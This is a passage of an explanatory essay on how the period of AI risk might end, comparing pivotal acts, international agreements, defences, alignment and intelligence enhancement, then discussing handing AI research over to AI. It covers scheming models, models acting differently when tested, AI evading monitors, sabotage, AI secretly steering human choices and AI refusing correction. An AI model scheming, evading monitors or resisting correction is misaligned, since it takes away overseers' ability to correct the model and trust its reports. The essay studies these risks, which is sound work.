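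### Casper's five conditions

Casper calls whoever controls transformative AI the "regime". It could be one company, several governments, or a mixture of people and AI systems. He gives five conditions for it to meet, and thinks the danger is much more likely to go on indefinitely if any of them fails:

1. Exclusivity. The regime keeps out anyone who would cause havoc with the AI. This is hard because rivals catch up fast. Five groups released similar image or video generators between April and November 2022. A leader that tried to hold its rivals back might also break laws against spying or monopolies.
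2. Benevolence. The regime works for a good future instead of its own profit or power. Casper is doubtful, since most billionaires already have more than they could want and still don't put other people first.
3. Stability. Nobody overthrows the regime or corrupts it. The longest-lasting government Casper knows of, the Republic of Venice, survived for 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time.
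4. Alignment. The regime's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe.
5. Resilience. People can respond to disasters and survive them. Casper describes this one as very nice to have.

Exclusivity also gets harder to maintain every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two chips in ten years, because 3^10 is about 59,000. Inspectors couldn't keep track of projects that small, which is why MIRI's draft agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs.

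Alignment research deals mainly with one of the five conditions. Audits, regulators and controls on chips help keep dangerous actors out and restrain careless ones. Emergency powers and better cybersecurity help people survive whatever goes wrong. Most of this is work for governments, and Casper worried that researchers neglected it because technical puzzles are more fun. One reader replied that alignment research could also help with benevolence, by making it easier for well-meaning developers to compete. Casper agreed, but pointed out that a terrorist with a powerful AI that did exactly what he wanted would still be very dangerous.

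### Would another danger follow?

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the problem isn't really about AI. If new technologies keep making irreversible destruction easier, people will eventually need a way to govern all of them, and a solution may not involve AI. Work on one technology delays that need. His earlier *Handling destructive technology* (2016) described solving AI control as "delaying the inevitable", but well worth doing.

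Christiano told Casper that solving alignment would buy an unknown amount of "subjective" time before the next thing goes wrong. Subjective time depends on how much happens, not on how many years pass. If AI packed fifty years of research into five, a weapon that had been fifty years away would arrive in five, and legislators would have only five years to prepare for it. Christiano hoped that politics would change in the meantime, which would be more likely if the next danger were a long way off.

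Casper answered that many useful measures apply to all dangerous technologies and many others only to AI. He wouldn't say which mattered more, but he suspected that people were neglecting the AI-specific ones.

Christiano's point makes the task easier in one way, because a time-bounded plan only needs a regime to meet the five conditions for a limited time. A regime that lasted a century would give people the stable period that MIRI wanted, as long as they could replace it with something better at the end. A regime that nobody could remove might be worse, even if it kept the peace for longer.

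### One decisive act

The fastest proposed ending is what Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expected five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. He argued that a developer who builds only weak, harmless AI would not stop them.

His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He doesn't advocate this, and picked it as a slight overestimate of how much power an AI would need for a pivotal act. The AI would have to design microscopic machines and send them to find every chip on Earth, and an AI that could do that could also kill everyone.

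Many people have looked for a gentler version, a "pivotal weak act" that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks none exists. He argues that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the one trying to stop them. If people could beat them with their existing abilities, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. So the AI has to do something its makers couldn't do themselves, and they can't train it by trial and error, because they can't make a thousand failed attempts at an act like burning the world's chips. An AI could safely post sensible arguments about AI risk on social media, but the next company would carry on regardless.

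In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called the whole idea misguided. He expects aligned AI to reduce the risk through many contributions, none of which has to be decisive. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI would need to grow explosively, for example by securing computers that such an AI could otherwise take over. Yudkowsky's argument works if one AI has to defeat everybody else at once, but it is much weaker if thousands of AIs can each make the world a little harder to take over and have enough time to do it.

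Christiano also objects that a company able to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to treat it as a threat to their existence. The act would achieve exclusivity immediately, but benevolence and stability would depend entirely on one company. Only the company would know whether it meant to stop at destroying the chips. Other people could rebuild the chip industry over a decade or two, but only if the company let them.

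Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first developer of safe AGI to shut down all the others by force. A company with that plan has to hire people who are willing to sabotage other firms. Outsiders won't trust these employees, who will also find it harder to trust each other as the company grows. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Rivals will hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their lives, and race harder.

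Critch accepts both premises of the argument for a pivotal act: that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first developer therefore has to stop the others itself. He argues that well before it has AGI, it will have lesser capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders who didn't think they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone. He would even like humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet, provided that AI companies don't prepare them.

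One commenter replied that people favour pivotal acts because they don't expect governments to listen, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Later events partly support Critch. AI companies have let officials test models with alarming hacking skills, and Britain's NCSC has changed its advice as a result, though these steps fall far short of shutting down a dangerous project.

### Many actions by many institutions

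In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed reaching the same outcome through smaller steps taken by different groups. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running a rogue AI. If one company built all of this, it would be a pivotal act. Critch instead proposes that some states and companies design the devices and others install them in their own territory. He thinks this is safer because the world doesn't change all at once, and easier because nobody has to fear that one group is about to seize control.

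Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than his only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suspected the answer was a world dictatorship.

Others questioned whether the system would work reliably. Recognising rogue AI requires processing a lot of complicated information, so a clever AI could probably hack the system and suppress the alarm while moving to computers out of range. False alarms would also be a problem. If the system checked ten million computers a day and made one mistake in a billion checks, it would destroy an innocent computer about every hundred days. Eventually, one of those computers would be in a country that regarded its destruction as an attack.

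MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, gives details that Critch's example lacks. It would put a council in charge that began with the United States and China, and each country could independently check that the other was complying. Anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, and any that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and then more forceful disruption.

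These are fairly good answers to Yudkowsky's questions, but they confirm that the process involves coercion. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

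If several governments are in charge and really do restrain each other, no single one has to be benevolent. Two governments that agreed to divide the world between them would not restrain each other. The governments could inspect each other to see whether each part of the arrangement was in place, though they might never agree on a date when the danger had ended. Countries could also leave the arrangement one at a time, which protects people against a bad regime but means that one large country could bring the danger back by leaving.

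### Defences that no single attacker can beat

If defences were good enough to stop anyone from doing catastrophic harm with a powerful AI, it would matter much less who had one. Restricting access would be almost unnecessary, and governments wouldn't have to monitor everyone with a few chips.

A reader of Critch's essay suggested that the first developer of safe AGI could use its lead to end the period of acute risk. Its AI could help make vaccines against new viruses, negotiate between rivals, and threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, rather than shutting down every AI in advance. The reader admitted that attackers often have the advantage, and that a careful developer might fall behind while it worked on safety.

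Scher and colleagues don't think defence can be enough. They point out that biological weapons are hard to stop and that superintelligence might produce entirely new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

That may be too pessimistic, since defences like clean indoor air would work against many different diseases. But this ending is the hardest to confirm. Testers can try to break into a computer network, but nobody can test a defence against a weapon that nobody has thought of. A single invention could also undo this ending, so people would have to keep improving the defences indefinitely.

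In return, this ending concentrates power less than the others do. Hospitals, software firms and city governments would each own part of the defence, and most of it would give them no way to attack anyone. The exceptions are defences that depend on watching people, such as checks on who orders DNA, and those need limits on what officials may do with the records. As Toner accepts, the defence might not stop a misaligned superintelligence, so this ending still needs an answer to the alignment problem.

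### An alignment method that everyone uses

Before concluding that researchers had found a way to align superintelligence, Scher and colleagues would want to see an alignment field with years of success at related problems and an established consensus that its methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. They cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

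Surveys could establish whether researchers agreed. But the researchers could all be wrong in the same way, and their record of success would come from AI weaker than the AI they were about to build. Agreement is therefore a clear test for this ending, but it could give the wrong answer, and people might not be able to undo the mistake once a superintelligence was running.

Every developer would also have to use the method. Safety researchers call the extra cost of making an AI safe the "alignment tax". Some developers would skip the method if it doubled the cost of training, though even reckless companies would want it if it also made AI more useful. If 50 organisations could build superintelligence and each independently had a 98% chance of using the method properly, there would be only a 36% chance that all 50 did. An aligned superintelligence might be able to contain the misaligned ones,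 but then its owners would be policing the world, with all the problems of a pivotal act.

Alignment also does not make an AI's owners benevolent. An aligned superintelligence might give them economic, military and technological power that nobody could match, and Scher and colleagues fear that they could make their rule permanent. A misaligned AI may not obey a dictator. Solving alignment removes that obstacle, which is a good reason to decide who will control superintelligence before anyone builds it.

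### Smarter people, and a long halt

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for leaving alignment to more intelligent people. It compares today's researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold and couldn't tell they were wrong. Researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so other people could understand their motives far better than an AI's.

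The plan can't succeed during an AI race, because many of these researchers would have to spend years or decades on alignment, and AI companies would have to shut down first. Enhancement is therefore a way to reach the previous ending rather than a separate ending, and the halt has to last until enhancement works.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, or 105 points on the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

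He considers several methods:

- Editing the genes in adults' brains might add two or three standard deviations at best, because much of the brain's development is already over.
- Brain implants would need over a million connections, and those he describes had fewer than 10,000. Their electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded.
- Simulating a scanned human brain on a computer could distort the person's values. Partial success might also be a major step towards AGI, which is the very thing that the halt is meant to prevent.
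- Making a baby from a cell with many favourable genetic variants is the method that he expects to work.

Scientists choose the variants with a genetic score that predicts intelligence. The gain, in standard deviations, is roughly

√(share of the variation in intelligence that the score explains) × strength of the selection.

Benson-Tilsen thinks repeated selection among cells in a laboratory could reach a strength of ten standard deviations. With a score that explains one-ninth of the variation in IQ, the gain would be 10/3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. A better score would help, but nobody knows whether the formula still works so far outside the normal range. The main technical obstacle is that scientists don't yet know how to give the cell's DNA the right chemical marks, which control the genes that an embryo switches on.

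The embryo screening that parents can buy now offers far smaller gains. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the American company Nucleus Genomics estimates that choosing the top-scoring embryo out of ten adds about 7 IQ points compared with an average one. That is a fifteenth of what Benson-Tilsen is aiming for, and a 2019 study estimated a gain of about 3 points. An advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately pick out the cleverest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The leading American association of fertility doctors thinks clinics shouldn't use this kind of screening yet.

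The children would then have to grow up, and even if the first were born in 2030, which would be remarkably quick, they would not turn 25 until 2055. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. This ending therefore requires a much more durable halt, achieved for example by dismantling the chip industry.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen treats this as a serious risk in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA is human intelligence amplification). He expects enhanced people to speed up theoretical research the most, because it depends on difficult ideas and needs little equipment. Inspectors would also find it the hardest research to detect. Enhanced people might help regulation less, because it depends more on explaining the danger to people and giving them time to take it in. A country that saw a rival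 raising a generation of geniuses might rush to build AGI before they grew up.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, still thinks that intelligence enhancement would lower the risk overall. He asks whether making everyone less intelligent would make the world safer. If it wouldn't, then more intelligence would help unless the present level happens to be exactly the best one, which seems unlikely. He admits that this isn't a proof. The argument also leaves out timing, which matters a great deal here because a theoretical breakthrough could end the halt before anyone had solved alignment.

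The danger involving power depends on who gets the treatment. The book's website discusses enhancing a carefully chosen team and says that people could reasonably fear a power grab. It recommends starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everybody would have access, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. In that case, nobody could choose which enhanced people worked on AI. Access would also be unequal at first. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, describes families already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

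Ordinary people would also have trouble telling whether the plan had worked. They could see that the researchers were brilliant but might be unable to follow the researchers' solution to alignment. They would then have to trust it because of who produced it, much as they would with research done by AI. Trusting a person is probably safer, but nobody has experience with people this intelligent.

### The endings compared

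People could combine these endings. Good defences would limit the damage if one country left an agreement, and an agreement could give researchers time to solve alignment. A pivotal act is the hardest to combine with the others, because planning one destroys the trust that the others require.

| Ending | Condition most in doubt | Who could tell? | Could people undo it? | Main new danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
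| Pivotal act | Benevolence | Everyone would see the act, but not what its authors planned next | Only if its authors let them | One company rules everyone |
| Many institutions | Stability | Governments that inspect each other | Yes, one country at a time | Worldwide surveillance, and governments that rule together |
| Strong defences | Resilience to unknown attacks | Testers, for known attacks only | Yes, with one new weapon | False confidence, and some surveillance |
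| Widely used alignment method | Benevolence | Researchers, who could all be wrong | Probably not, once a superintelligence is running | A few owners gain permanent power |
| Enhanced people during a halt | Stability of the halt | Perhaps only the enhanced people | They could stop enhancing, but not reverse it in people already born | A genetic elite, or faster secret AI research |

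## When could people hand the remaining work to AI?

Most of these endings still need decades of research, and in many plans AI does that research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A and Greenblatt's Plans C and D all lead to a handoff, in which people give AI authority as well as work.

People can keep a fairly weak AI safe by limiting what it can reach and checking what it does. A capable enough AI could get past those limits, and checking would become too slow. Suppose people would need 25 years to solve alignment and the nearest rival is three months behind. AI would have to do the research 100 times as fast, and it would lose most of that speed if it had to wait for people to understand each result. Once limits and checks no longer worked, safety would depend on whether the AI was trustworthy and had good judgement on questions that nobody could check.

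### Why hand over to a weaker AI?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, describes a nearly complete handoff. AI would develop its own successors, protect people from outside dangers such as a rival's misaligned AI, and decide when to build something more capable. People would still make the long-term choices, such as how the Earth should be governed. The AI would have to remain corrigible, which means letting a chosen group of people correct it or shut it down.

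Redwood Research would much rather have more time for safety work before a handoff. If nobody can gain that time, it thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best option left, provided the AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. It expects that level of capability to be roughly that of top human experts.

A weaker AI is less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less dangerous if stolen. It could also be fast enough, since an AI no cleverer than the best experts might still work over 30 times as fast as they do. A cleverer AI might work 500 times as fast as people rather than 20. On a job that would take people two years, that would save about five weeks, which matters little if people need several months beforehand to make the handoff safe. On a twenty-year job, it would save nearly a year. But the first AI could work out whether a faster successor was worth the risk, and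 give the question far more thought than people have time for.

Redwood Research worries that companies may put off handing authority to AI while they continue to scale up, because the handoff sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model. They would then have to trust a system that is harder to judge.

There may also be no AI that is both good enough for the job and reasonably weak. The work might require learning from very few examples, as the best human researchers do. An AI that learned that efficiently could train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything.

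### What the AI has to be like

Besides not scheming, an AI that takes over the remaining work has to do well on confusing questions that come with little feedback, such as which research to pursue or when to slow down. It also has to stay trustworthy through the equivalent of decades of human work. Redwood Research suggests aiming for the judgement of top human experts, but these experts disagree strongly with one another, and nobody really knows what level is enough.

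The first AI only has to be good enough for each later generation to be wiser and better aligned than the last. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points that meet this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

Keeping AI trustworthy as it advances would take extra research, which might require anywhere from a tiny fraction of the effort spent on capability to ten times as much. If the next advance takes two months and keeping it trustworthy adds half as much work again, the AI needs a month's lead over a rival that skips the extra work. Redwood Research guesses that, after a good start, AI would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of staying trustworthy with about that much lead. No such handoff has happened yet, so this guess can't be checked against past cases.

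Its proposed testing has three stages:

1. Rule out anything that would make the tests misleading. The AI might be scheming, or behave differently because it notices the test. Somebody might also have tampered with its training data, or be able to hijack it later.
2. Test its behaviour and judgement. Some tests have to show that good behaviour carries over to work that people can't check.
3. Improve the AI until it does well, without training it merely to pass.

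The essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt with the first stage, which may be the hardest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to be misaligned.

### As trustworthy as the people it replaces

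In 2025, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed a more modest standard, which compares the AI with the people who would otherwise oversee the work. If the AI is more trustworthy and more capable at everything the job involves, replacing them makes the project safer. People leak secrets, make mistakes and tell colleagues what they want to hear, so the AI could meet this standard without being perfectly aligned.

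Developers could check an AI's abilities much as employers check a new hire's, by talking to it and watching it work for several months. They could also remove a year of safety research from its training data and see whether it makes the same discoveries.

Trust is harder to establish. Clymer argues that an AI that behaves well in realistic tests will probably behave well in the job, unless it was faking. The job may be much longer than any test, so the AIs would have to keep extending the tests as the job went on. He compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small nudge but not after a large one.

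Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. Clymer suggested doing it in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitates three months of a top researcher's work would help build and check one that can do six months' work, and so on. After eight doublings, an AI could do 64 years' work. At each step, people would mainly need to check whether the successor was only pretending to be faithful.

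Another reader asked what a developer should do after finding a scheming model. Training it not to show signs of scheming may only teach it to hide them. One reply was to use the detector only to reject models, and to train a replacement by a different method. Suppose the detector catches 90% of schemers and never rejects an honest model. If half of the new models are schemers, about 9% of those that pass will be schemers. If 95% are, the share rises to about two-thirds. Rejecting models therefore works well only if honest models are fairly common among the new ones.

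An honest AI could also lack the right skills. One commenter imagined putting a kind musician in charge of the economy. The musician might ruin it even though their kindness was real.

Comparing an AI with one person also leaves out the danger of using many copies of it. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of being a saboteur, there will be about ten saboteurs and 990 colleagues who might catch them. If 1,000 copies of an AI share a single 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of the copies is a saboteur and a 1% chance that all of them are. Clymer's argument therefore requires the AIs' failures to be no more correlated than people's. He suggests training them on different data and with different methods, but it would be hard to show that this had worked.

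His standard is also relative. If the people in charge can no longer keep up, an AI could be safer than they are and still be very dangerous.

### Should the AI defer to people?

Redwood Research wants AI to leave the lasting moral choices to people. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would eventually let AI make most of those choices too. On this view, AI could be smarter and more virtuous than people, and could decide quickly enough to cope with an intelligence explosion. It should think about moral questions for itself and change its values when it finds good reasons, instead of locking in what people believe today.

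One such question is whether to create huge numbers of people whose lives are only slightly good. Some philosophers count every life worth living as a gain, while others count only lives above a certain level of welfare. Suppose a future contains a trillion lives, each with a welfare of 1. Its total value is one trillion on the first view. On the second view, if the required level is 2, each life falls short by 1 and the total is minus one trillion. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a reflective AI is more likely than people to find the right answer, and that people might ignore the answer if they disliked it.

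Before the handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming. The AI would also need stable preferences, skill at philosophy and a record of good decisions with less at stake, such as in running a company. People might still object to losing their say. The reply is that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that people could keep control of nearby resources while AI directed what happened in distant space.

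Voters can remove their representatives, but an AI that follows its own moral conclusions might refuse correction, so a mistake about its character could be permanent. A corrigible AI lets people change their minds, but it also gives great power to whoever it obeys.

People don't have to decide at the first handoff how much moral authority to give AI. A corrigible AI could help them reach a stable period, when they could consider giving AI more. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of efforts to prevent handoff in the short term, because such efforts make it less likely that handoff will ever happen. That is a real drawback, but people can correct a delay more easily than a handoff to the wrong AI.

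### What companies have handed over so far

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the whole process by which companies delegate AI research to AI, so the term includes some work that AI does without being given authority. They divide this process into execution, review and decision-making.

| Part of the work | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writes over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and does 5.7 days' work for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | Give instructions and supervise |
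| Review | Monitors other AIs and filters the warnings | Read about 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic |
| Decision-making | Designs the experiments in some projects | Set the overall direction and approve major steps |

Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, by Anthropic's definition, AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. That definition doesn't support the paper's inference that companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that people still make the most important decisions.

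Even so, the increase is very fast. The evidence for it comes from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic cautions that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

Companies have gone further in handing review to AI. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and human safety reviewers read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the reviewers read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

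These numbers match Anthropic's figures but omit some of its safeguards. The 50 transcripts are the highest-priority cases that remain after more automated checks, and staff also see what AI does when they supervise it. Another monitor checks every action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before an AI carries it out. In August it blocked about 21,000 actions out of a billion.

The system as a whole is harder to assess. Anthropic hasn't extensively tested the last steps, in which AI summarises the warnings and people review them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in AI's work and counting how many go unnoticed, much as American airport security adds images of fake weapons to its screens. They also point out that an incident with 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to review at the present pace, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

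Speed matters because an AI can keep acting while it waits for review. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the AI.

Pistillo and colleagues write that leading companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028, with no people directing, reviewing or approving the work. They cite a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic and a post by OpenAI. Anthropic is less definite in *When AI builds itself*, saying that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

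Such forecasts are usually about what AI will be able to do. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. A company could have one and still require people to approve each new model, so forecasts of 2027 or 2028 are better evidence of when a complete handoff might become possible than of when it will happen.

### Safe because the AI is weak

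Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's present models are safe enough because they probably can't do much in secret, are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways nobody has noticed, and would probably run into safeguards if they did try to cause harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, a small example of AI helping to judge the safety of AI.

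In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

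Safety that depends on a model's limited capabilities won't last until a handoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 0.1%. If a more capable successor is just as likely to be misaligned but would then have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5%, or 50 times higher. Any AI that could take over safety research would need to be much more capable, so the case for trusting it would have to rest on evidence about alignment, which METR found inadequate.

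The point when people could hand the remaining work to AI may be approaching. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic also uses fairly little of its AI research and development compute for safety work, about 6% in one week in July. That would cover the extra research Redwood Research describes only if the amount needed were near the low end of the possible range. The 6% is a conservative estimate, though, and some safety research needs more human expertise than compute. METR had planned to verify the safety share, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped from the study's scope partway through.

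### Are companies choosing a handoff?

A deliberate handoff requires a developer that can refuse to go ahead if the AI isn't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risk was low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and its chief executive and board can veto big advances in capability, but the company can change the policy at any time. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do.

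Anthropic still makes some sacrifices for safety. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers a critic by citing decisions such as delaying the release of Mythos. Anthropic has given up its promise to slow down on its own and is now asking for a wider slowdown. Amodei called for this and for regulation in September, but President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

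Meanwhile, the pressure to remove people grows as AI does more of the work. If a project has ten steps that take people a day each, and an AI can do any step almost instantly, automating the first step cuts the project from ten days to nine. By the ninth step, automation cuts it from two days to one, which doubles the speed. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Without that wait, the same session could finish five times as fast.

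Competition can even lower the standard for a deliberate handoff. Redwood Research would hand over when its best guess was that this was better than the alternatives, and it admits that this could eventually mean accepting extreme risks. Suppose a handoff today has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and another year of work would reduce that to 10%. If the year itself carries a 5% risk, waiting brings the total to 14.5%, so the company should wait. If reckless rivals raise the risk of that year to 40%, waiting brings the total to 46%, so the company should hand over now, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than in the first case.

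So far, companies seem to be handing execution and review to AI more because of competition than because they judge it ready. People still have authority over the biggest decisions, and companies could choose to keep it that way. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but it hasn't said which ones.

Requiring a person's approval may not give people much control over AI. Clymer imagines AI completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person still presses the button to approve each deployment. He would say that the company had already handed control to AI, because the person couldn't tell if something was wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI assistant was secretly promoting one option chose that option 86% of the time. They suggest that companies deliberately give their decision-makers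 some bad AI proposals and record how often they reject them.
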